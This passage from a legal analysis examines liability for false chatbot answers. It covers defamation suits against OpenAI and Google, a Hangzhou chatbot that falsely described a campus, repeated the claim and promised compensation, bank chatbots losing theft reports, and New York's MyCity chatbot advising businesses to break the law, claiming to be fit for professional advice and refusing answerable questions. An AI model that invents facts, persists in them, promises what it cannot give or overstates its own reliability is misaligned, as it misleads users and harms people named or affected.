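The second ground was that Walters had not shown fault. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, or of how OpenAI had fallen short. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing hallucinations, and Walters did not try to rebut this. He argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it made such mistakes. Cason answered that this would amount to strict liability, because a developer would be liable for every error however careful it had been. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was aware that it probably was, and he had no evidence of this.

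Walters admitted at his deposition that the output had not harmed him. He could not recover punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

Goldman thinks such a weak case can teach only a little about stronger ones. He also sees a problem in measuring OpenAI against industry practice, since a company of its size more or less sets that practice and will nearly always meet it, while smaller developers may not. AEI is more positive and argues that the ruling gives developers a reason both to warn users and to reduce errors. The incentive to warn is stronger, though, because writing a warning is much cheaper than making a model accurate, and if the warning removes the defamatory meaning, a court never reaches the question of care. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that warnings will remain as effective.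 She argues that as people come to trust AI and use it at work, it will be harder to maintain that a reasonable user does not read its output as fact.

*Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a case in Delaware Superior Court, may test this. Robert Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, alleges that Google's AI tools falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes, and lists 22 such outputs from August to October 2025. He had complained publicly since 2023, and Google's legal department had received two letters from him before the first of these outputs. One person allegedly told him they believed an accusation. On 24 July 2026, a judge refused to dismiss the claim.

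In that decision, the judge did not yet rule on warnings. Google mentioned a disclaimer, but at this stage the judge had to accept Starbuck's version of events, and his complaint did not discuss one. For the purposes of the motion, Google assumed that AI output can be defamatory. Starbuck also relies on a statement by Google's AI that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that this figure is unreliable because Starbuck's own case is that the AI makes things up about him. If he can prove that readers believed the accusations and that Google ignored his complaints, he will have much of what Walters lacked.

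### The promise of 100,000 yuan

The claimant in Hangzhou was the user himself. On 29 June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a college in Yunnan province, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, the chatbot repeated the claim. According to City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay*, the chatbot also promised him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong and advised him to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court, which handles online disputes. The chatbot acknowledged the error only after Liang supplied the college's own admissions information. He took its advice and sued the developer for 9,999 yuan, about $1,400.

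According to Song and Wang, two lawyers who wrote about the case, the court dismissed the claim in December 2025. Chinese newspapers reported the ruling in January 2026. The court considered the promise first. 浙江法治报 (2026), a legal newspaper in Zhejiang province, explains that under Chinese law only a human being or a legal person can make a binding declaration. An AI is neither, so it could not bind itself. The judges held that, for the same reason, it could not act as the company's messenger, agent or representative, so the promise was not the company's either.

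That left Liang's claim about the wrong information. Sixth Tone reports that the judges classed the chatbot's answers as a service, not a product, so Liang had to prove that the developer was at fault and that the error had harmed him. A later article in 浙江法治报 (2026) sets out the two duties they used to judge fault. A provider must warn users conspicuously about what its AI cannot do, and must use technical measures common in the industry to make answers more accurate. The judges found that the developer had done both and that Liang had suffered no harm. Neither side appealed, and the judgment is final. Gowling WLG, an international law firm, describes the approach of Chinese courts as "strict on illegal content and transparency, pragmatic on accuracy".

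Cason used the warning in Georgia to decide what a reader would have understood, but in Hangzhou the warning was part of the developer's duty. A company there that hid its warning in the small print might have been at fault for that reason alone, and even a conspicuous warning met only half of what the judges required.

The ruling on the promise is easy to accept on these facts, because no sensible person would think a software company had offered to pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) over a mistake about a college campus. But the court's reasoning, that an AI has no legal personality, is broader than the case needed. The same is true of a chatbot that quotes a bank's interest rate, and if it were enough to free the company, no chatbot could ever commit its deployer to anything. A court can instead treat a chatbot's words as the deployer's own. A better reason for Liang's defeat is that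 the developer had never used the chatbot to announce terms of compensation.

### Why the outcomes differ

| | Munich | Georgia | Hangzhou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sued | Publishers named in the answer | Radio host named in the answer | The user who asked |
| Did the user believe the answer? | The court saw no reason for readers to doubt it | No | He found the error by checking |
| Remedy sought | An order to stop | Presumed and punitive damages | Compensation |
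| Proof of fault needed | No | Yes | Yes |

The Munich ruling differs from the other two mostly because of the remedy and the standard of fault that goes with it. If Walters had asked a German court to prohibit the accusation, he would not have had to prove negligence or loss. He might still have failed if the court had found that nobody would read the summary as fact or that ChatGPT was unlikely to repeat the accusation. The publishers would have had a harder time in Georgia, where they would have had to show what a careful company does. Google's failure to check the summary after their complaints would have been useful evidence, though.

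A disclaimer's effect also depends on the type of claim. In a defamation case, the company warns the reader, but the person harmed is someone else, who never saw the warning or agreed to it, so the warning can defeat the claim only by changing what readers believe. A user who sues over his own loss, as Liang did, has received the warning himself, and a court can fairly ask why he ignored it. On this point alone, a disclaimer ought to work better against a bank's customer than against Walters.

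The purpose of the system points strongly the other way. OpenAI cannot check in advance what ChatGPT might generate about every person and lawsuit, and Cason was evidently worried that a stricter rule would make it impossible to offer such a model. Users of a general-purpose chatbot can also usually find a better source. Riehl had the complaint, and Liang found the college's website. A bank's chatbot has to be right about the bank's own accounts, fees and procedures, which the bank itself sets. A careful customer looking for a better source would consult the bank's website, but that is where she found the chatbot.

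### A warning under a bank's or airline's chat window

Suppose a bank's chatbot tells a customer that she can close a savings account early without a charge. She opens the account because of this, and later pays €150 to get her money out. The line "AI can make mistakes. Please check important information." appears under the chat window.

The bank will find it hard to argue, as OpenAI did, that she could not have understood the answer as fact. People ask a bank about its charges to get facts, and the bank provided the chatbot to supply them. The Munich judges' remark about usefulness applies more strongly here, since a chatbot is of little use to a customer who has to check every answer against the terms and conditions. The bank could better argue that she relied on the answer unreasonably, but such a general warning gives that argument little support, as it would have for Air Canada. A message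 beside the answer that the chatbot cannot see the charges for this account would give much stronger support, like the notices Riehl received that his link had not opened.

The bank could also use the warning as evidence of care, as the developer in Hangzhou did. It would then also need to show what it did to make the answers accurate. OpenAI's evidence about how it trains its models would not be enough for a bank that uses one of them, because the customer's complaint is about which documents the bank connected, what it tested and whether it read the transcripts. A court could also reasonably expect more accuracy from the bank than from OpenAI, because a bank has a limited number of charges and can restrict the chatbot to approved answers about them, or have it pass such questions to staff. OpenAI has no comparable option for a chatbot that takes questions on any subject.

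The bank might also write into its terms that it accepts no liability for the chatbot's answers. None of the three rulings depended on such a clause. In the EU and the UK, a court will enforce a standard term like this only if it is fair to consumers. A bank that invites questions about its charges but disclaims all responsibility for the answers would have trouble defending the term.

The fault requirement applies to her claim for the €150, at least if she sues for negligent misrepresentation. Courts in Georgia and Hangzhou both refused to infer fault from an error alone, whereas the tribunal in Moffatt's case came close to doing so. Walters lost on the question of fault largely because he brought no evidence. A customer with a small claim is unlikely to hire an expert on language models, so much will depend on whether the court expects the bank to explain its testing or expects her to prove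 that the testing was inadequate. An order to stop, like those the courts in Munich and Hamm granted, avoids the fault requirement but does not return her money.

### Why the EU Product Liability Directive does not cover a wrong price

Product liability requires no proof of fault, so it might seem to solve this problem. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces the 1985 directive for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems that people use over the internet, and makes the developer liable as the manufacturer. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove one.

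Disclaimers have little effect under these rules. A manufacturer may not exclude or limit its liability to the injured person by contract, and according to the directive's preamble, warnings are not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe.

However, the directive compensates only for death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property other than the product itself; and the loss or corruption of data that the person does not use for work. The preamble excludes pure economic loss, which is money lost without any injury or damage to property or data. That rules out the bank customer's €150 and the difference between a full fare and the discounted fare that a chatbot wrongly promised. A customer might have a claim for the cost of restoring family photographs that a faulty chatbot wiped from her account, but not for money she lost because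 it misled her about the price of storing them.

The definition of a defect causes a second difficulty. A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect, and a wrong price does not make anything unsafe. Even dangerous advice may fall outside the rules. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong advice does not make a newspaper a defective product. An Austrian reader had been injured after following a printed tip to leave grated horseradish on her skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. According to the new directive's preamble, information is likewise not a product. Whether a chatbot's false answer counts as information or as a software malfunction is still unsettled.

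The Hangzhou court classed AI answers as a service, which meant users had to prove fault. The EU has classed the software as a product, but a customer who has lost only money is in much the same position. The European Commission proposed a companion directive to make fault easier to prove in claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025. The customer must therefore rely on national law on contracts, careless statements and unfair practices.

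## Bank chatbots and the findings of financial regulators

A customer who loses money because a chatbot gave her a false answer usually has to prove that the company using it was careless. Banks also have duties that apply even when nobody has said anything false. When a customer reports a theft from her account, for example, US law gives the bank a fixed number of days to investigate. If the chatbot doesn't recognise the report, the bank can miss the deadline even though everything the chatbot told her was true.

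The CFPB warned of this problem in June 2023 in *Chatbots in consumer finance*. The bureau has since withdrawn much of its guidance and cut back its examinations of banks, but the statutes the study relies on remain in force, and customers can enforce some of them without the bureau.

### How the CFPB made its study

The bureau's staff read complaints from the public and combined them with market research, company announcements and academic papers. They did not report testing any bank's chatbot or counting how often one gave a wrong answer. Their study is good evidence of the ways a chatbot can fail a customer, but it can't show how common those failures are.

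The complaint database also leaves out people who get a straight answer in good time, as the bureau's Erie Meyer noted the following week in an interview for Marketplace's *For banking customers, AI chatbots may have trust issues* (2023). The American Bankers Association answered the study with a survey in which 95% of account holders rated their bank's customer service as good or better, according to FOX Business' *Banking industry pushes back on CFPB's warning over use of AI chatbots*. But neither side had measured how well the chatbots worked. The survey question covered customer service in general, so it would also count satisfied customers who always go to the branch.

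The bureau's best-known figure, that about 37% of the US population used a bank's chatbot in 2022, came from the research firm Insider Intelligence. The bureau also put the number of users at just over 98 million. That is roughly 29% of the US population that year but close to 37% of adults, so the percentage probably refers to adults.

The bureau's figure for savings is less reliable than its finding that all ten of the largest commercial banks used chatbots, which came from its own review. The bureau wrote that chatbots save $8 billion a year, or about $0.70 per conversation, but its source was a 2017 forecast by Juniper Research.

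### What customers complained about

The evidence on doom loops is the most convincing part of the study, because customers could describe a loop accurately without knowing how the chatbot worked. One person received a collection notice for a debt they said they did not owe. The company's chat kept telling them to log in, but they had no account. Another customer tried to pay a credit card bill on its due date, got stuck in a loop with the virtual assistant, and expected a late fee and a mark on their credit record. A third spent two weeks trying to reach a person about a credit report that a mortgage company could not open, while a refinancing was on hold.

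Some chatbots also failed to recognise that a customer was disputing a transaction. The bureau explained that a chatbot may recognise a dispute only when the customer uses particular words, which is hardest on people with limited English. In its main example, a chat service promised a customer an open dispute and a conditional credit within 48 hours, but neither appeared. The customer went back, received the same promise, and was in a third conversation when they wrote to the bureau.

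That customer referred to "agents", so some or all of the replies may have come from employees. If so, this is a case of employees losing track of a dispute too. The bureau also named "highly scripted representatives", alongside chatbots, as a cause of missed disputes. A right to reach a person would have helped this customer only if that person could open a dispute and check that it had been saved.

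There is less evidence on wrong answers, at least for language models. Much of the industry still used menus and keyword matching in 2023. To show that language models make mistakes, the bureau cited tests of ChatGPT, BlenderBot, LaMDA and Bard, none of which was a bank's customer service chatbot. Those models are now long out of date. The bureau also suggested that automated systems may be less likely than staff to waive a fee, but its source was a news investigation of software that sets apartment rents.

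The study also covers data security. Customers type account numbers and other personal details into chat windows, which makes the transcripts attractive to thieves. In 2018 hackers inserted code into a chatbot that the developer Inbenta supplied for Ticketmaster UK's payments page. The attack affected 9.4 million people and exposed 60,000 payment cards. Criminals can also build their own chatbots. In May 2022 scammers posing as the delivery company DHL used one to show victims a photograph of a damaged parcel and collect extra "shipping costs".

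Deleting transcripts quickly would leave less for hackers to steal but would also destroy the customer's best evidence of what the chatbot told her. A bank can reduce the conflict by keeping the transcript and removing card numbers and passwords from it.

The bureau doubted that competition would lead companies to fix bad chatbots. Borrowers generally can't choose the company that services their mortgage, and nobody chooses a credit reporting company. Customers who can choose discover how good the support is only after they have opened an account and something has gone wrong. A bank can therefore save money by making its staff harder to reach without losing many customers.

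### A stolen card reported to a chatbot

The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act protects consumers when money leaves their accounts electronically. Neither the Act nor Regulation E, which contains the detailed rules, was written with chatbots in mind.

Suppose a thief takes a woman's debit card and withdraws $300 from a cash machine on Sunday, 31 May 2026. She notices on Monday morning, logs in to her bank's app and types into the chat, "Someone took $300 out of my account and I can't find my card." The chatbot matches "account" and "$300" to a stored article about how recent withdrawals may take a few days to show their final amount. She tries twice more, gets the same article and goes to work. On Friday the thief withdraws another $900. The following Monday, 8 June, she reaches an employee, who blocks the card.

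Under Regulation E an unauthorised withdrawal is an "error", and the bank must investigate once the customer gives notice of it, orally or in writing. She has 60 days from when the bank sends the statement that shows the withdrawal. Her notice must allow the bank to identify her and her account, and must explain as far as possible what went wrong. Her first message seems to do all of this, since she had logged in and gave the amount. If it counts, these deadlines follow for the $300:

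| Deadline | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| 15 June (10 business days) | Finish investigating, or credit her account provisionally and continue |
| 2 business days after a provisional credit | Tell her the amount and date of the credit |
| 16 July (45 days) | Finish the longer investigation |
| 1 business day after finding an error | Correct it |
| 3 business days after finishing | Report the result to her |

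The bank may hold back up to $50 of the provisional credit if it reasonably believes that a theft took place. Longer deadlines apply to new accounts, foreign transfers and purchases made with a debit card.

The employee who blocked the card on 8 June would probably open an investigation that day and count ten business days from then, to 23 June if the bank observes Juneteenth. Nobody at the bank has seen the message of 1 June, so the 15 June deadline passes without a result or a credit, and the bank is in breach.

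The official commentary on Regulation E lets a bank require customers to report errors only to a telephone number or address that it has disclosed, so the bank could reply that she should have telephoned. But the bank must then have reasonable procedures for referring customers to that number or address if they try another way. An article about recent withdrawals doesn't refer her anywhere. The chatbot neither recorded her report nor gave her the right number, either of which would have kept the bank safe.

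The date of her notice also affects how much of the theft she bears. A customer who reports a stolen card within two business days of learning about the theft bears at most $50. After that, her share can rise to $500 if the bank shows that an earlier report would have prevented the later withdrawals. She gives notice by taking the steps reasonably necessary to inform the bank, whether or not any particular employee receives the information. She therefore bears at most $50 of the $1,200 if her chat message of 1 June counts as notice, but may bear $500 if only the conversation of 8 June counts.

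She would have an easier case than Moffatt had against Air Canada because she would not have to prove that the chatbot made a false statement, that she reasonably relied on it, or that the bank was careless. The Act lets her sue for her actual loss, an additional $100 to $1,000, and her lawyer's fees if she wins. A court can triple her damages in some cases, for example if the bank neither credited her account in time nor investigated in good faith.

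The bank does have a defence if its breach was unintentional and resulted from a genuine error, even though it had procedures reasonably designed to avoid such errors. The bank's care therefore matters again, but the bank has to prove it. It would have a fair argument if it had tested its chatbot on the many ways in which people report a theft and its staff regularly read samples of real conversations, but not if it had only checked that the chatbot responds to the word "dispute".

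Customers rarely sue over such sums, and many account agreements send disputes to private arbitration and rule out class actions. The private right of action is still worth having because it does not depend on who runs the CFPB.

In its press release, the bureau advised banks to avoid making a chatbot the main way to get help when it is reasonably clear that the chatbot can't meet customers' needs. For reports of theft, a bank could follow this advice by sending every message that mentions missing money or a lost card straight to staff. Some of those customers would just have forgotten a purchase, but missing a theft is worse than wasting a few minutes of an employee's time. Sending these messages to staff would also lower the containment rate, so a manager whose bonus depends on that rate might disagree.

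### The study's standing in 2026

The study never had legal force. The bureau wrote in an endnote that it did not intend to impose obligations or interpret any statute. When the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, the study contained no binding rules on chatbots for it to withdraw.

A more important withdrawn document was the bureau's advisory opinion of October 2023 on the Consumer Financial Protection Act, which requires large banks to answer customers' requests for information about their accounts in good time. The bureau had interpreted this to mean that a bank may not put unreasonable obstacles in a customer's way, such as making her deal with a chatbot that does not understand her request. Banks still have a legal duty to answer, but the bureau has withdrawn its guidance that a bad chatbot can breach it.

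The bureau had also planned a binding rule, but it never took effect. In August 2024 the White House announced that the CFPB would propose letting customers reach a human by pressing a single button, as ABA Banking Journal (2024) reported. The bureau also intended to specify when a chatbot is unlawful, including some cases in which customers believe they are talking to a person. Consumer Reports sent the bureau a memo recommending what the rule should say about chatbots and telephone menus.

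The bureau's press release and blog post about the study are now in its web archive, under a banner warning that the information may be outdated. In the blog post, the bureau said that giving customers inaccurate information can be an unfair, deceptive or abusive practice, and that it had repeatedly found this, including when customer service staff gave wrong answers. Archiving the post did not repeal the prohibition, but consumers have no private right of action under it, so the bureau's retreat matters most here. If a chatbot gave thousands of customers the wrong overdraft fee, either an authority would have to act or the customers would need another legal basis for a claim.

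The CFPB is much less likely to act than it was in 2023. Protect Borrowers, a US non-profit that campaigns for borrowers, says the bureau planned only a few dozen examinations for 2026, all of them virtual. Shetty, in *AI Chatbots in Consumer Finance*, says the bureau's staff was cut by nearly two thirds and most of the relevant examinations had stopped. Protect Borrowers opposes the cuts and Shetty writes for a compliance company, so neither is neutral, but their accounts are consistent. Shetty still advises banks to take the study seriously because it describes how chatbots break existing laws.

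Complaints have meanwhile become a less reliable guide to what is going wrong. Berry (2026) reports in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* that the bureau received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million the year before. The bureau says credit repair firms and social media influencers are abusing the system, and it is changing its complaint portal. Consumer lawyers think the changes will deter genuine complaints. April Kuehnhoff, an attorney at the National Consumer Law Center, accused the bureau of "aggressively discouraging actual complaints" in an interview that the center republished in part (National Consumer Law Center, 2026).

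Both could be right, and either would make the 2023 study hard to repeat. Mass-produced complaints make the few about chatbots harder to find, and a more demanding form discourages people who have already spent an hour failing to reach their bank.

State authorities can fill only part of the gap. State attorneys general can enforce the federal ban on unfair, deceptive and abusive practices against many lenders and state-chartered banks. They cannot sue a national bank directly under that ban, and most of the largest US banks are national banks. They have to rely on the bureau's regulations to act against national banks, or on state consumer law, which varies by state.

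States and cities are also writing new rules. Colorado's Department of Law has adopted AI rules that expressly define financial services to include loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). This matters for chatbots because borrowers can't choose their servicer or debt collector, the problem the CFPB identified in 2023. Maine and Utah require businesses to disclose a chatbot in some cases, according to *NYC Proposes Rule To End AI Chatbot Doom Loops* (Farrington, 2026). With disclosure, the woman with the stolen card would know she was typing to a machine, but her report still would not reach the fraud department.

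New York City's consumer agency proposed a ban on doom loops in October 2026, citing new research on automated customer service by Protect Borrowers and Columbia Law School's Center for Law and the Economy, according to Protect Borrowers' *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026). Protect Borrowers campaigns on these issues, so its research deserves the same scrutiny as the figures banks publish about their own chatbots.

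### Routine requests

Banks can reasonably argue that chatbots handle simple requests well. Bank of America's chatbot, Erica, can check a balance or find a past payment at any hour. By October 2022, nearly 32 million customers had used it in more than a billion interactions. The bank reported in 2024 that over 98% of customers got the answers they needed from Erica, in 44 seconds on average.

A high success rate on such requests is plausible. A balance is a number in the bank's records, so the chatbot only has to identify the request and look it up, and the customer can usually tell at once whether she got what she asked for. Erica also did not use a language model to compose its answers at that time, so it could not hallucinate a fee. But the 98% is the bank's own figure and, like a containment rate, may include some customers who gave up.

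Klarna, a Swedish payments company with a banking licence, reported in February 2024 that its language model chatbot had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's customer service chats, and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. A fall in repeat enquiries is better evidence of success than a high containment rate, because customers whose problem remains unsolved tend to come back. It is not proof, since some people give up instead, and others don't learn for months that an answer was wrong.

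In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting staff again so that customers could always speak to a person. The early figures may still have been accurate, because a chatbot can handle the easiest two thirds of conversations well while the company has too few people left for the rest.

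In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts and said that a voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime to handle them. In August the bank reversed the cuts and admitted that it had misjudged how many people it needed. The mistake came to light because employees could see the queues and had a union, whereas a bank's customers can't see how many others are stuck in the same loop with a bot.

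American lenders are now using AI for harder tasks. PYMNTS's *What Happens When a Borrower Tells AI ‘Still Too Much’?* (2026) describes borrowers who have fallen behind using AI to ask for more time or smaller payments, with staff reviewing cases where the borrower still can't afford the new terms. This seems sensible, because the borrower's answer triggers the review and the chatbot doesn't have to detect that she is in trouble. But it works only if she feels able to refuse the first offer. A borrower who is ashamed of her debts, or who thinks the offer is final, may accept payments she can't keep up.

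Many customers still don't trust banks' chatbots. Crosman (2026), in *Consumers don't trust banks' chatbots. Can this be changed?*, reports experts' view that banks still have work to do to earn trust in themselves and their chatbots. Some distrust is useful if it makes customers double-check an answer about a fee, but it does little for a customer when the chatbot fails to register her report of a theft, because she has no answer to check.

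### Regulators outside the United States

Financial regulators in other countries have mostly studied how firms govern AI rather than how often their chatbots fail. In October 2024, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission published a review of 624 uses of AI, in operation or development, at 23 banks, lenders, insurers and advice firms. Just over half of the firms had a policy that considered fairness to consumers or bias, and even fewer had one on telling consumers about their use of AI. The review covered uses ranging from credit scoring to marketing, so it is only indirect evidence about chatbots.

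Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, looked at a selection of banks in 2024 and found that they generally used generative AI to assist staff, not to deal directly with customers. This keeps an employee between the model and the customer, much as European insurers did when they held their chatbots at the proof-of-concept stage. But an employee who pastes in the model's answer without reading it adds no protection, and employees are more likely to do this when they are under pressure to answer quickly.

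In India, a committee set up by the Reserve Bank published a survey of 612 banks and other financial firms in August 2025. About a fifth used or were developing AI, and customer support was the most common purpose. Again, the survey did not measure whether customers got correct answers.

Since July 2023 the UK Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty has required financial firms to support retail customers without putting unreasonable barriers in their way. This general standard could apply to a doom loop, but "unreasonable" is open to interpretation, as Mr W found when the ombudsman rejected his complaint against Santander.

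A British customer reporting a theft would be in a much stronger position than Mr W. Under the UK's payment rules, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the business day after learning of it. It must also provide an appropriate way to report a stolen card at any time. If it doesn't, the customer is not liable for the losses unless she acted fraudulently. The rules come from an EU directive, so similar ones apply in Ireland.

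They also give a bank a direct financial reason to keep customers who are reporting theft from getting stuck in a chatbot's repeated, unhelpful replies. The bank may rely on a telephone line instead of the chatbot, but if nobody answers the line at three in the morning and the chatbot offers only an article about pending payments, the bank will probably bear the loss from what the thief spends in the meantime.

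## Wrong advice from government chatbots

Public agencies use chatbots to explain the law, often to people without a lawyer. A wrong answer from an airline's chatbot may cost a passenger the difference between two fares, but a person who follows a city chatbot's wrong advice about the city's own rules may break the law, and the city can then fine her. In the United States she will rarely get anything back, because courts seldom hold a government to what it told someone.

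### New York City's MyCity chatbot

In autumn 2023 New York City added a chatbot for business owners to MyCity, its new website for city services. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's Azure AI and drew on more than 2,000 city web pages. The city promoted it as a way to learn about regulations and avoid fines.

The Markup, a non-profit newsroom that investigates technology, tested New York City's chatbot with questions a business owner might ask. The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, first published in March 2024, reports that the chatbot said landlords did not have to accept tenants with housing vouchers. In New York, refusing these tenants is illegal except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives. The chatbot also said that a restaurant could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids, and that employers could take workers' tips. It suggested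 that funeral homes could conceal their prices, which federal rules prohibit. Rosalind Black of Legal Services NYC, a legal aid organisation, tested the chatbot herself, and it told her that landlords could lock out a tenant.

The chatbot once gave a reporter the right answer about vouchers, but when ten of the reporter's colleagues then asked the same question, all ten got a wrong answer. A deployer that tries each question only once could easily miss such an error. The Markup chose its own questions, so its tests don't show how often the chatbot was wrong overall. It also could not establish whether anyone had acted on the false answers.

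The chatbot's page gave visitors little reason to doubt its answers. It described the chatbot as "trained to provide you official NYC Business information", and a small note said the chatbot might occasionally produce incorrect content. The page suggested checking the links in each answer, but many answers had none.

Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City's AI chatbot*, reported for the Associated Press that Mayor Eric Adams conceded some answers were wrong but left the chatbot online. The city added a more prominent warning not to use the responses as legal or professional advice. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that when a reporter then asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes. The same article quotes Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business, who had told a panel that March, about the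 Air Canada case, "That can't happen to government." He meant that the city could not afford to lose people's trust, but his statement was also nearly right as a prediction that governments would not be held liable.

The city later corrected some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take, but the chatbot then refused some questions it could answer. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes two tests of this. When auditors asked about business waste, the chatbot replied that it knew only about city government topics, but it gave a detailed answer when they asked again. It gave no useful answer to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" until the auditors put the words in a more usual order, which suggests that people with limited English fared worst.

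The city told the auditors that the chatbot was over 95% accurate. The auditors recalculated the rate from the number of questions people had asked and got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. They also reported that 71% of feedback was negative, while the city put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses. Both figures are probably based on the same 50 complaints, the first as a share of the 70 people who left a rating and the second as a share of the answers to more than 2,200 questions. Neither figure measures how often the chatbot was wrong, because dissatisfied users may be more likely to leave a rating, and an employer who believes a false answer about tips has no reason to complain.

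In late January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the city had taken it down by 4 February, leaving a notice that the "beta test has ended". No court or regulator had ordered the city to remove it. The mayor was looking for savings to help close a $12 billion budget gap, and a member of his transition team had read the press coverage. His administration has nonetheless begun to adopt AI, according to City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026).

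### A restaurant that stopped taking cash

Suppose a restaurant owner asked the chatbot in early 2024 whether she could stop accepting cash, relied on its answer that she could, and was fined. The city can fine her up to $1,000 for a first violation. Her natural argument would be **estoppel**, a doctrine that prevents someone from going back on a statement after another person has reasonably relied on it and would be harmed by the reversal.

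Estoppel claims often succeed against private businesses, but New York courts allow them against government only in exceptional cases. In 1988 the state's highest court let New York City revoke part of a building permit that the city had issued by mistake, and the developer eventually had to remove 12 storeys from a tower near Park Avenue. The judges thought the developer could have discovered the mistake by checking the zoning rules. Since an official permit did not bind the city, a chatbot's answer almost certainly would not either if users had been warned to double-check it.

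A restaurant owner misled by a city's chatbot would have a better argument against punishment than for compensation. In 1973 the US Supreme Court held that a company prosecuted for discharging waste into a river must be allowed to show that federal regulations had misled it. The owner could make a similar appeal to fairness against a civil fine, though she would be less certain to succeed. To win a claim against the city for negligent misrepresentation, she would have to show that it owed a duty to her in particular and not just to the public, which is difficult when anyone can use the chatbot.

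The advice about tips and vouchers differs because following it harms people who never saw the chat. An employer who kept his staff's tips owes them the money whatever the city told him. If the chatbot's answer changed the law for him, his workers would suffer for the city's mistake. So would a tenant whose voucher a landlord refused, if the answer excused the landlord. Compensation from the city would be fairer than estoppel, but the employer or landlord would face the same problem of duty as the restaurant owner.

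### Charles Richmond's disability pension

The leading federal case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Charles Richmond was a Navy welder until his eyesight failed. He then drew a disability pension and drove a school bus part-time. He would lose the pension if he earned 80% or more of his old job's current pay in a single year. Before Congress changed the law in 1982, he would have lost it only if he earned that much two years in a row.

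In 1986 Richmond had the chance to work overtime and asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn without losing his pension. The specialist described the old rule and gave him an official form written in 1981, when that rule was still in force. Richmond earned $19,936 that year, against an average of $12,494 in the previous four, and lost six months of pension, worth $3,993. The extra work gained him about $3,400 before tax instead of $7,400. A retrieval chatbot that draws on an outdated page makes the same mistake as the specialist.

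The Supreme Court ruled against Richmond. Justice Kennedy, writing for six of the nine justices, relied on the Constitution's Appropriations Clause, which lets money leave the Treasury only as a statute allows. The pension statute denied Richmond the money, so no court could award it. Kennedy reasoned that if courts could, officials who disliked a limit on benefits could override Congress by advising people that the limit did not apply. He added that Congress had considered claims like this one and rejected them. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for many wrongs its employees commit, but it excludes misrepresentation, whether careless or deliberate.

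Justice Stevens agreed with the result but called the constitutional argument "nothing but a red herring". He wrote that Congress had already set aside money for pensions and that the dispute was only about the rules for paying it out. Two justices dissented. The majority left open whether estoppel could ever succeed against the federal government when the claimant is not asking for public money. By then, the Court had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed.

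In 1989 Congress made an exception for Social Security. If a Social Security Administration employee wrongly tells someone that she is not eligible for benefits, and she doesn't apply as a result, the agency can treat her as having applied on the day she received the wrong information, or the day she became eligible if that was later. The statute refers to misinformation from an "officer or employee". A chatbot is neither, so a claimant misled by one would have to argue that employees had written or approved its answer. That argument is plausible if the answer was stored text, but much weaker if it was a hallucination.

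### Promises by public bodies in England and Australia

English courts use a doctrine called **legitimate expectation**. In 1999 the Court of Appeal stopped a health authority from closing a home for severely disabled people because it had promised the residents, among them Pamela Coughlan, that they could live there for as long as they chose. The judges weighed the unfairness to the residents against the authority's mainly financial reasons for closing the home. A US court would have been far less willing to hold the authority to its promise.

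The doctrine protects only a promise that is "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification", and a public body could argue that a notice saying its chatbot's answers may be wrong is such a qualification. A court will also not usually order a public body to do what its statute forbids. Richmond would probably have lost in England too, because the limit on his earnings was in the statute. The claimant must normally bring a claim within three months, and a successful claim rarely leads to damages.

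An English business might do better by suing for negligence. In the 1990s the owners of a guest house in Cornwall recovered money from the district council after its environmental health officer insisted on expensive alterations to their kitchen that the law did not require. Courts have since been wary of extending that decision. An ombudsman can recommend compensation for wrong advice without applying any of these legal tests, but the recommendation is not binding as a court order would be.

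An Australian case shows how automation can make a claimant's position worse. The tax office sent a man named Pintarich a computer-generated letter which indicated that a lump sum would settle his debt. He paid it, and the office then demanded more interest. In 2018 the Full Federal Court held by two to one that the letter did not bind the office, because no official had decided to waive the interest. The court in Hamm, by contrast, held Aesthetify liable for answers that no human had decided on. If courts followed the Australian majority, agencies that automated more of their statements would be bound by fewer of them.

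### The US tax agency's online assistant

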